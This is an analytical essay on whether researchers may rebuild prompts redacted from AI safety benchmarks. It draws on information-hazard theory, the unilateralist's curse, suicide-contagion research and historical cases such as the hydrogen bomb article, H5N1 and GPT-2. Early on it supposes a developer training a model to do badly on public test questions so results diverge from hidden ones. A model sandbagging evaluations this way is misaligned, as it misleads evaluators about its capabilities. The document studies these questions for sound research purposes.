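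The public benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality. The team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Most of the worries concerned biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then checked the benchmark against US export rules.

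This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept private and used to test the proxies. They applied an "unlearning" method, meant to remove hazardous knowledge, to a small open model called Zephyr-7B. The model's score on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its scores on the private questions were similar to its public scores both before and after unlearning.

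In this case, an outsider who saw only the public questions would have reached much the same conclusion as someone who saw all of them. This is good evidence that nobody needs to rebuild the 122 questions to check that result. But the evidence comes from one small model and one method, and a developer could make results on the two sets differ by training its model to do badly on the public questions. The publisher of the hypothetical benchmark could run the same comparison and report whether models behave differently on the 40 hidden prompts.

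The 122 questions would also be a particularly bad set to restore. Experts picked them from a much larger pool because they were the most sensitive, so an attacker would learn more from them than from 122 questions chosen at random.

### Whether restoring public text adds anything

All 40 dangerous-capability prompts in the example are in an older public dataset, so a rebuilder could argue that restoring them adds nothing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same reasoning to AI models, treating the added risk as minimal if a model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests treating information as high-risk only if it gives people a significant capacity to cause harm beyond what is already widely available.

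The argument works well for a researcher who restores the prompts on a private machine, runs a test and deletes them. It is weaker for one who publishes the restored list, because the list saves other people the work of selecting prompts. Suppose the older dataset has 600 prompts and a reader needs half a minute to judge each one. Reading them all takes five hours, while reading the 40 on the restored list takes 20 minutes. That difference would matter little to a skilled attacker, but a novice might gain much more than time, because even after reading all 600 they couldn't tell which 40 an expert would have picked.

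Bostrom described this kind of risk as an attention hazard. Someone who wants to cause harm has countless options and must search for a good one, so a list of the best options helps even if every item is public. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), Kevin Esvelt applies the point to citations of public hazards. He argues that each citation seems nearly harmless, but that together they bring dangerous technical details within everyone's reach. He deliberately left the references out of his own paragraph about such hazards. By his standard, the benchmark's publisher had already made a mistake by naming the older dataset beside each redacted prompt.

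How much harm a restored list can add depends on how the prompts were chosen. If weapons specialists chose the 40 prompts because they would help an attacker most, the list contains valuable advice. If a program flagged every prompt that mentioned a certain chemical, the list adds little, because anyone could repeat the search. A label that names a broad harm category also reveals little, but one that explains why a prompt is dangerous might reveal a lot.

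A US court considered a similar question in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check a draft for accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued. The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. The government accepted that some of it was public but said the danger came from presenting certain concepts together.

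In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication of the disputed passages of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He found that the article contained vital concepts that weren't in the public literature, so the case wasn't purely about assembling public facts. But he also wrote that, even where the information was public, the court had to recognise the skill needed to select and understand what was relevant. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a weapon sooner.

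Experts disagreed about how much the public sources revealed. The physicist Hans Bethe told the court that the published literature didn't contain the design described in the article. *The United States vs. The Progressive* excerpts the opposing opinion that many competent scientists might work out the design from public documents and ordinary reasoning.

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the ban. It had learned that the government had mistakenly declassified two secret reports, which had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years. Newspapers and magazines had also printed relevant material. Warren refused. He held that the mistake hadn't legally put the reports in the public domain, and said he couldn't tell whether foreign scientists or agents had seen them. He also saw a marked difference between specifying the few concepts that mattered and mentioning many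 that might or might not matter, as the press articles had done.

The ban didn't last. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, a Middle Tennessee State University encyclopedia entry, recounts how physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. The government gave up after another newspaper published a second letter from a member of the public. An appeals court cancelled the ban, and the article appeared in November.

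Warren's reasoning supports the view that selecting and explaining public facts can make them more dangerous, but it carries little legal weight because no higher court endorsed it before the case collapsed. Forty benchmark prompts are far less dangerous than the design of a hydrogen bomb, and a US court would be much less willing to ban them. The physicists' letter is a closer parallel because it pointed to documents that anyone could read, much as a source link does, and the government still thought it worth keeping secret. The attempt to suppress the article also drew attention to it, which Bostrom describes as a common result of clumsy secrecy.

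Recent work on biological AI models indicates more directly how much removal protects while the sources stay public. Developers sometimes leave data about dangerous viruses out of the training material. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that someone with access to the excluded data could restore the lost performance for about $80 in computing costs. For a genome model, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) report in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that the filtered knowledge came back quickly in some cases and with more difficulty in others.

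Redacting a prompt from one benchmark has the same weakness as long as an older dataset still contains it. A publisher that believes the text is dangerous should also ask the host of the older dataset to restrict it, just as some biosecurity proposals would limit access to the most dangerous pathogen data at its source. If the publisher has done nothing about the public copy, that is some evidence that it doesn't regard the 40 prompts as a serious threat. But it may not know the copy exists, so a rebuilder who finds one should tell the publisher first.

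### What self-harm text can do to a reader at risk

The best evidence on dangerous self-harm content comes from studies of news coverage. Suicides tend to rise after prominent reports of a suicide, which researchers call the Werther effect. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* summarises a meta-analysis of 31 studies, which found that the risk of suicide rose by 13% after extensive reporting. When the reports described the method, suicides by the same method rose by 30%.

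Studies of celebrity suicides show a similar pattern. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, studied South Korea from 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides increased by an average of 16.4% within a day of reports that a celebrity had died by suicide, and that people also imitated the methods. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* estimates that the US had about 1,841 more suicides than expected in the four months after the actor's death in 2014, and that most of these involved the same method. The timing and the method suggest a connection, but studies like these can't prove that the coverage caused the deaths.

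Content matters as well as volume. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 hypothesis paper that summarises research on imitation, notes that prominent newspaper coverage, especially if it described the method, was associated with the start of suicide clusters among adolescents. Reports about people who coped with a crisis were associated with fewer suicides. Some of the 60 forum posts may also be about coping, and a harm category wouldn't distinguish them from the rest.

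These figures can't be applied directly to a benchmark. News of a celebrity's death reaches millions of people who feel they know the person, while a restored dataset may have a few dozen readers. The 13% and 30% figures come from coverage of celebrities, and the same 2020 meta-analysis by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found no clear effect for reporting on suicide in general. The findings about method are more relevant, because a description can make a method easier to call to mind, and this might also happen to someone reading an anonymous post. People also seem to be influenced more by someone of their own age or sex, so a teenager in distress might identify more with another teenager's post than with a news report about an actor.

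A private copy on a researcher's computer is very unlikely to reach such a reader. If the researcher posts the file online, search engines may index it, and someone looking for this kind of material could find 60 examples in one place, without the replies and moderators that a support forum provides. AI developers might also collect the file as training data, and a model trained on it could repeat a detailed description to a user in distress.

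The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish advice for journalists on reporting suicide, most recently in 2023. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) lists the 14 recommendations. The two organizations advise journalists to include accurate information about where to get help, and not to describe the method, name the place, report the details of a suicide note, or use photographs, recordings or social media links. The benchmark's publisher masked the posts but left the links in place, which conflicts with the advice on links even if nobody rebuilds the prompts.

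The advice seems to change what journalists write. Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled before-and-after studies and found that reports were 33% more likely to leave out the method after guidelines came out. Only three studies measured suicides, too few for a firm conclusion about whether the guidelines save lives. So there is better evidence that method details are dangerous than that telling people to omit them prevents deaths. Still, a researcher loses very little by leaving them out of a paper.

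Methods are harder to leave out of a test. If a researcher removes the method from a post before giving it to a model, the model may respond differently, and the result will no longer show how it treats the original. A reasonable compromise is to test the exact wording in private and use paraphrases without the method in papers, talks and messages to colleagues.

### Distress among researchers and annotators

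Unlike a vulnerable stranger who comes across harmful text, people who work with it normally know what they are about to read and can prepare for it. But they may have to read a great deal of it, especially annotators, who are paid to label examples one after another. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, suicide and self-harm for OpenAI, through a contractor that paid them less than $2 an hour. Some said the work had left them mentally scarred. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

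Those workers saw large amounts of material over months, and the moderators also had to view images and videos. Reading 60 forum posts is much less of a strain for most people. It could still be hard on someone who has self-harmed or lost a relative to suicide, and the manager assigning the work may not know who has that history.

There is limited research on how this kind of material affects the people who work with it. Under the guidelines for journalists, editors should recognise that covering suicide may affect their staff, but Scotti Requena and colleagues left this recommendation out of their analysis because none of the 15 studies they included had assessed it.

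Annotators and outside readers at risk need different precautions. Letting annotators decline the work, limiting how much they read in a day and offering counselling will help them, but not a stranger who finds the file online. Restricting the file to two people protects strangers but leaves those two to read all of it. An AI model can do much of the grading so that people read less, although someone should still check a sample.

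Every team that rebuilds the posts exposes more people to them, which is a reason to ask the publisher to run the test instead. But when a researcher knows what the posts contain and chooses to read them, the risk of distress is mostly their own, so it is a weak reason for a publisher to refuse access. It is a better reason not to assign the work to a student who may feel unable to say no.

### Content that is illegal to keep or share

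Data protection law covers text about people. Other laws restrict content because of what it shows or teaches, and a researcher can break some of them just by downloading the content.

The strictest rules concern child sexual abuse material. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess or distribute such images, with no general exception for research. It offers a narrow defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them to the police. UK courts treat deliberately downloading an image as making one. A researcher who suspects that a source link leads to this material should leave the link unopened and report it to a hotline such as the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US.

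Most of these laws deal with images, so they usually don't cover text prompts. But Canada's law covers some written material, and the UK prohibits possessing written advice on how to sexually abuse children. The UK offence probably doesn't cover a prompt that only asks for such advice, but it might cover a file that includes a model's answer.

Laws on encouraging self-harm or suicide generally depend on intent. In England and Wales, it is a crime to do something that could encourage or assist another person's suicide or serious self-harm if the person doing it intends to encourage or assist it. Australia has a similar federal offence for online material that promotes a method of suicide. A researcher who restores forum posts to test a model doesn't have this intent and is unlikely to commit either offence, even by publishing the posts carelessly. US law varies by state. In 2014 the Minnesota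 Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging suicide because it restricted too much speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it.

Dangerous-capability prompts carry more legal risk in some countries than in others. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, it can be an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online. Academic research can count as a reasonable excuse, but a researcher may have to convince the police of this after an arrest. In the US, possessing such information is usually legal, but teaching someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction is a federal crime if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows the recipient plans to use it for one.

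US export controls also apply to information. One set of rules covers technical data about military equipment, and another covers technology with both civilian and military uses. Sharing controlled information with a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the US. Both sets of rules mostly exempt published information, so they probably don't restrict 40 prompts copied from a public dataset. They might restrict a model's answer that contained new technical details. Nuclear weapons are a special case because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment someone produces it, whatever its source. The government relied on that act in its case against *The Progressive*.

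### When a weak barrier is worth keeping

A redaction that takes only an afternoon to undo won't stop a determined person, but it may put off people who are less skilled, less patient or acting on impulse. Sharing the restored prompt removes that obstacle for everyone, so a rebuilder could be wrong to argue that nothing is lost because the redaction was easy to undo.

Lewis and colleagues explain that whether it helps to make information harder to get depends on who might misuse it. If the only likely attackers are a few highly capable groups, publishing an easy discovery does little harm, since they probably know it already. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it themselves.

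Some of the best evidence that small obstacles prevent harm comes from suicide prevention. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Jane Pirkis and colleagues found that physical barriers at places where people often died by suicide cut deaths there by 86%. Deaths at nearby sites rose, but the total number of such deaths in the cities they studied fell by 28%, so many people evidently didn't look for an alternative. But a fence is very different from a redacted prompt, and nobody appears to have measured how many readers give up when they find a placeholder instead of the text.

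Making the text harder to recover probably helps more with the self-harm posts than with the dangerous-capability prompts. A person in crisis may search impulsively and stop at the first obstacle, while someone planning an attack can spend an afternoon getting past it. But readers can already reach a linked post in one click, so removing the links would protect them more than any rule against rebuilding.

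AI agents weaken the case for friction further. An agent that can identify a stranger from an interview for a few dollars could probably find 40 prompts in an older dataset in minutes, and could do it for a user who knew nothing about the field. Friction also disappears for all later readers once one person posts the restored list, as the government discovered when newspapers began printing letters about the hydrogen bomb.

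Restricting access can also keep out people whose work would make everyone safer. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent its use as a weapon. Lewis and colleagues note that this also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. A publisher can likewise be wrong about how dangerous its 40 prompts are, or about how models respond to them, and secrecy makes such errors harder to catch. But those laboratories found the mistake by studying samples shared with them, which is closer to a publisher granting access than to an outsider rebuilding the text.

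## Whether one researcher may overrule a publisher's redaction

A researcher who rebuilds any of the 120 missing prompts in the hypothetical benchmark assumes the right to overrule the publisher's decision to remove them. That decision will sometimes have been a poor one, but the publisher may know things that the researcher doesn't, and once one person posts the text online, it is public however careful everyone else has been.

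### Where a redaction gets its authority

A redaction has no legal force of its own. A court can ban publication, as one briefly did in the hydrogen bomb case, but a benchmark's publisher is usually a university group, a company or a non-profit deciding what to put in its own file. A reader who restores the text may break privacy law, but that would be true even if the publisher had encouraged them.

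The case for deferring to the publisher therefore depends on what it knows and what it has promised. The publisher has read all 120 prompts, while an outsider may know only their harm categories. It may also have reasons it can't give, because explaining why a prompt is dangerous can point readers to the dangerous part. And it may have made promises to contributors, such as telling a forum's moderators that it would keep certain posts private. An outsider who doesn't know about that promise can still defeat it by publishing the posts, and the moderators will then probably refuse the next team that asks.

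However, publishers have their own interests. A developer could redact the prompts that its own model failed, and nobody could tell from the placeholders. Redaction can also hide honest mistakes, which are probably more common. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and estimated that about 6.5% contained errors, including 57% of the virology questions they examined. They could find these errors because the questions were public. A test that only counts refusals may have a lower error rate because it has no answer key to get wrong, but at 6.5% about eight of the 120 hidden prompts would be faulty.

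Publishers also have an incentive to redact too much, because people will blame them if someone misuses a prompt, but rarely if a redaction keeps others from running a check.

This shows that a publisher can be wrong, but it doesn't show that a researcher who rebuilds the prompts is more likely to be right. The simplest way to find out whether a redaction is justified is to ask the publisher why it made it. If the publisher replies that two people asked it to remove their posts, the researcher should accept that even without proof. The researcher has much less reason to defer to a publisher that won't give any reason and whose own model tops the ranking.

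### Access agreements and public links

Some researchers have promised not to rebuild what a publisher redacted. PhysioNet, which distributes hospital records for research, makes users of its restricted files agree not to try to identify any patient and not to share their access. Anyone who signs such an agreement and then posts the data breaks a promise, even if the data turns out to be harmless. The publisher shared the file only because of that promise, and may respond by tightening the rules for everyone else. Evidence of serious wrongdoing could justify breaking the agreement, but a researcher who finds some can usually take it to a regulator, an ethics board or a journal without posting the file.

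Someone who follows a public link has usually promised the publisher nothing. The linked website may have its own terms, but these don't always bind a casual visitor. In January 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Meta's terms didn't bar Bright Data, a data company, from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. So an objection to following the link usually has to rest on the harm it could do or the privacy of the person who wrote the post.

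A note asking readers not to recover the missing text falls between these cases. Readers who never agreed to it don't break a promise by ignoring it, but they can't later say they thought the placeholder was just a licensing formality.

The question is harder if a researcher with approved access to the full benchmark also finds the 40 dangerous-capability prompts in the older public dataset. Confidentiality agreements often exempt information that is already public or that the person obtained independently. But if the researcher used the approved file to learn which 40 prompts to look for, the search wasn't independent. Some software companies that imitate a rival's product avoid a similar problem by keeping anyone who has seen the rival's code off the team writing the new version. A research group could likewise give the rebuilding to someone who has never opened the restricted file.

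### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful researcher who has promised nothing has a reason not to rebuild redacted prompts, because other people face the same choice. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts only if they think the action would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most of them may see that, but it will still happen if just one gets it wrong, even if nobody is biased.

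In their model, each person's estimate is the action's true value, V, plus a random error. Suppose V is negative, so that nobody should act. The chance that one person wrongly judges it positive is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that the error is no greater than x. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose 20 researchers could each rebuild and publish the redacted prompts, that doing so would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all 20 refrain is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 64%. With five researchers it would be 23%, and with 50 it would be 92%. The risk for a group of 20 would fall to 5% only if each researcher made this mistake about once in 390 decisions.

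The unilateralist's curse is worst when an action is only mildly harmful, because few people mistake a very harmful action for a good one. If each person's error in estimating an action's value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one person in a group of five will take the action is 58% when its true value is −1, but only 11% when it is −2. Publishing a few dozen restored prompts will usually be closer to the milder case.

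The 64% figure also depends on the researchers deciding independently. If they have all read the same papers, or asked the same AI model for advice, they tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that at least one errs is then lower, falling to 5% if they always agree. But they also gain less from consulting one another.

One of the paper's historical examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He resolved to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

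### Remedies, and the harm that caution can do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel out the group's bias. One way to do this is to share evidence with the others first, which may settle the disagreement. But researchers thinking of rebuilding a prompt may not know who else is considering it, and a detailed discussion could spread the redacted text.

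Another way is for each person to correct their own estimate. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder bids below their own estimate. A researcher can similarly imagine being the only one of the 20 who wants to publish, and ask what the other 19 might have seen. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when true values and errors are both normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

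People can also keep their own opinion but defer to an existing law or custom, a vote, or their best guess at how a vote would go. If 20 researchers each have an independent 5% chance of error, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets it wrong, but less than a one in a billion chance that a majority does. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest member decide, reduces the risk from 64% to 5%.

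Deferring to the publisher, like the tallest-member rule, leaves the decision to one party. The publisher has the advantage of having read the prompts, but may have a stake in the decision.

Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out the people affected and anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was wrong. In the benchmark example, 20 researchers could vote on whether to publish the 60 self-harm posts without hearing from any of the people who wrote them.

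ARC Evals, which later became METR, applied this reasoning to its own work in 2023. It removed full transcripts of AI agents' work and detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses from a report on how well the agents could carry out tasks on their own. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall and that most of the relevant stakeholders would have approved, so an imagined vote would have favoured publication. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, and the group withheld the material as a precaution. It had some evidence that descriptions of its work could spread ideas, because the creator of Auto-GPT, an early program for running AI agents, said that an account of the group's earlier tests had inspired him.

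If ARC Evals was right about the benefits, a few cautious reviewers kept something useful from the public. Bostrom and colleagues call such cases "spoiling" and treat them as the same problem in reverse. They give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose a worthwhile check of the benchmark needs approval from the publisher, an ethics board, a forum, a data host and a funder, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one blocks it is 41%. ARC Evals reduced the downside of its own caution by letting safety researchers ask for the missing material and leaving open the possibility of publishing it later.

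A broader objection is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including the wider public might have backed Ellsberg. They also concede that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. They suspect that such deference is weaker in modern science, which rewards people for being original and first.

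The Ellsberg objection has some force for benchmarks. If a developer had hidden the prompts that its own model failed, someone should say so. But Ellsberg had to release the documents because they were the evidence, whereas a researcher could expose the developer by publishing the model's true score and showing the prompts to a few trusted people.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-documented attempt to redact scientific papers for safety began in autumn 2011. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the US had each written a paper describing changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread easily from person to person. The US government asked an expert committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both papers before *Science*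 and *Nature* published them.

In December the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the vote was unanimous. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority over publication, and the government's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the recommendations non-binding. The journals held the papers back anyway, and in January leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days.

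NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) recounts that the editors would consider redacted versions only if the flu researchers and public health staff who needed the full results could see them. The government started work on a secure way to share the results but hadn't found one by the end of March.

The board then reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further corrections. One author had clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it into the nose or windpipe. The majority concluded that the papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, that they might help people monitor the virus, and that withholding them could damage international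 cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper did enable near-term misuse and that any benefits would come slowly. The government accepted the majority's advice in April, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

People involved disagreed about the reason for the reversal. Ken Berns, a board member, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction couldn't work because no agency was willing to pass the details to those who needed them. Richard Ebright, a biologist who had opposed the research, called the decision practical, noting that much of the information was already public (Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted. The National Institutes of Health rejected the accusation.

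The episode gives some support to researchers who object to redaction without access. The editors of two leading journals refused to accept that arrangement, and a benchmark publisher imposes it when it blanks out 120 prompts and ignores requests to see them. But the people who reversed the H5N1 decision had read the full papers, heard from their authors and received a classified security briefing. They took less than four months. Someone who rebuilds and posts the 40 dangerous-capability prompts would be making a similar decision alone, with much less information.

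The board's later report lists four features that may justify restricting a flu paper: the risk of substantial harm, harm in the near term, weak or missing countermeasures, and misuse that needs little extra information or skill. A paper needn't have all four. Most one-line requests for help with a weapon would clearly lack the fourth feature, but a prompt that sets out most of a procedure might have it.

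### The botulinum sequence

In the botulinum case, researchers at California's public health department themselves withheld the new toxin's genetic sequence in 2013, after consulting several federal agencies. The journal waived its rule that authors must deposit such sequences in a public database. Korch (2014) states in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* that at least one body involved neither recommended withholding the sequence nor set conditions on publication.

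The department also withheld the bacterial strain. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reports that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for it. When CDC scientists tested the toxin on mice, they found that the antitoxin in the government's stockpile worked.

Scientists at another federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), worked out the sequence again from the strain and published it in December 2014. This was a form of rebuilding, but not by lone outsiders, since California had by then handed decisions about the strain and the sequence to the federal government, and the FDA team consulted the CDC. The CDC's early results showed that an existing antitoxin could neutralise the toxin. Susan Maslanka of the CDC told CIDRAP, a news service on infectious disease, that this made the sequence less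 risky to release.

Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the California team for warning of the danger while withholding the details, but thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner. He also argued that those laboratories could have received the sequence in confidence. To stop scientists from using secrecy against their competitors, he suggested that a neutral third party hold such data, or that the restriction expire on a set date.

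The California team had some reason to worry. A later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, notes that existing antitoxins neutralise the toxin, but 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard types. But the team was wrong to withhold the material from the people best able to assess the danger.

### GPT-2 and OpenWebText

The closest parallel in AI dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it released only a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). It also withheld the training data, WebText. But OpenAI explained in its paper that the data came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, and anyone could collect those links.

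Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists at Brown University, rebuilt OpenAI's unreleased WebText dataset and published the result as OpenWebText. It contained about 38 gigabytes of text from some eight million pages, close to the 40 gigabytes OpenAI had reported. In August 2019 they also released a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on it, which cost roughly $50,000 in computing. They argued that many other people could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

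Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made the opposite choice. He had trained his own version of GPT-2 and announced in June that he would release it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. Although he still doubted that GPT-2 was especially dangerous, he withheld his model because he thought someone would eventually build one that was, and that developers would by then need a habit of respecting one another's caution. His tests also showed that his model was much worse than OpenAI's, so he had less to lose by withholding it than he first thought.

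The two replicators disagreed, and the more confident one decided the outcome, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Leahy's restraint kept a model of this size off the internet for at most about two months. OpenAI released its own full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Events therefore seem to support Gokaslan and Cohen's view of the danger, but they don't refute Leahy's argument, which was about the next model. The OpenWebText dataset also turned out to be more useful than the copied model, and many researchers have since trained models on it. OpenAI mainly feared what the finished model could do, so publishing ordinary web pages added little risk of that kind. A labelled collection of weapons prompts is different because the text itself is dangerous.

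### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Their statement did not name the algorithms, and they decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

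Neither company withholds all such work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a standard cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people still rely on, so publishing the methods could help attackers before defenders have replaced it.

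Two companies found weaknesses separately, so others probably can too. Bostrom and colleagues describe this situation, and here the companies coordinated, which at least kept the more confident one from deciding for both. Their reason for secrecy should also weaken over time, because both plan to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027, though other organisations may take longer.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, argues that people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried and failed to break it. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories.

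Her distinction applies well to benchmarks. A publisher can keep a dangerous prompt out of public view and still let other people test the publisher's results. But she is defending research that looks for new weaknesses, not a right to publish details that someone else has withheld. And if secrecy only works for a while, a publisher has another reason to get the older copy of the 40 prompts restricted.

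### Private checks, reviewers and publication

A researcher can overrule a publisher's redaction by reading the missing text, showing it to one other person, or publishing it. The arguments apply very differently to each.

| Argument | Private check | Sharing with a reviewer | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher may have undisclosed reasons | Good reason to ask first | Good reason to limit what the reviewer sees | Strong objection |
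| The text came under an access agreement | Depends on the terms | Usually needs permission | Almost always a breach |
| Someone wrote the text about their own life | Applies as soon as the researcher opens the post | Adds another reader | Strong objection |
| One mistaken person can decide for everyone | Applies only if a copy leaks | Applies only if a copy leaks | Applies fully |
| The redaction may hide errors | Supports rebuilding | Supports sharing disputed prompts | Supports publishing the finding, but rarely the text |

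There is a good case for privately checking the 40 dangerous-capability prompts, since they are in a public file and the researcher has promised nothing. The unilateralist's curse hardly applies if researchers delete the prompts after reading them, because 20 people doing this leave the public no worse off than one person would. The curse does apply if they keep their copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 20 leaks is about 18%.

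Reading the self-harm posts is harder to justify, even in private, because the intrusion begins when the researcher opens the link. Wanting a complete dataset isn't a good enough reason to read posts that are still online, but suspecting that the publisher's score is wrong might be, if the publisher has refused to rerun the test.

If a researcher checks the hidden prompts privately and announces that eight are faulty, readers have to trust a claim they can't check, just as they did with the publisher. An independent reviewer can confirm the claim by reading those eight prompts, without seeing the other 112. Journal reviewers don't normally expect to receive text about weapons or suicide, so the researcher should ask before sending the prompts and get the reviewer to agree not to keep a copy.

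A researcher can usually correct the record without publishing the redacted text, by reporting the corrected score, how many prompts were faulty and what was wrong with them. Posting a program that follows the links and reassembles the file is very close to posting the file, since anyone can run it, although it won't retrieve deleted posts. The argument for publication is much stronger when the publisher objected only to copying, as with licensed pictures, and the material's owner has given the researcher permission.

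Some publishers will never reply. People who find flaws in software have long had this problem, and many tell the company privately and set a deadline for going public. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally allows 90 days. The deadline stops the company from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely, and it works because the company can fix the software in that time. A benchmark publisher can use 90 days to correct a score, remove a revealing link or arrange for someone to see the prompts, but it can't make a dangerous prompt safe to read. If the deadline passes, the researcher has good grounds for publishing the error, but the delay doesn't strengthen the case for publishing the prompt.

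## What dataset documentation should say about removed content

A researcher who finds 120 placeholders in a benchmark usually has to write to the publisher to learn why the text is missing, whether anyone may see it and how much the removal affects the scores. The publisher could answer these questions in the dataset's documentation. The main documentation standards in AI cover missing data, personal information and access, but they rarely require publishers to explain text they removed on purpose.

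### What a datasheet covers

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known standard. The idea comes from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing its performance and recommended uses. A dataset's creators answer dozens of questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who will maintain it. The table condenses the questions most relevant to redaction and gives answers for the hypothetical benchmark.

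| What the creators should explain | Answer for the 1,000-prompt benchmark |
|---|---|
| Whether the dataset is part of a larger set | Yes, 880 of the 1,000 prompts are readable |
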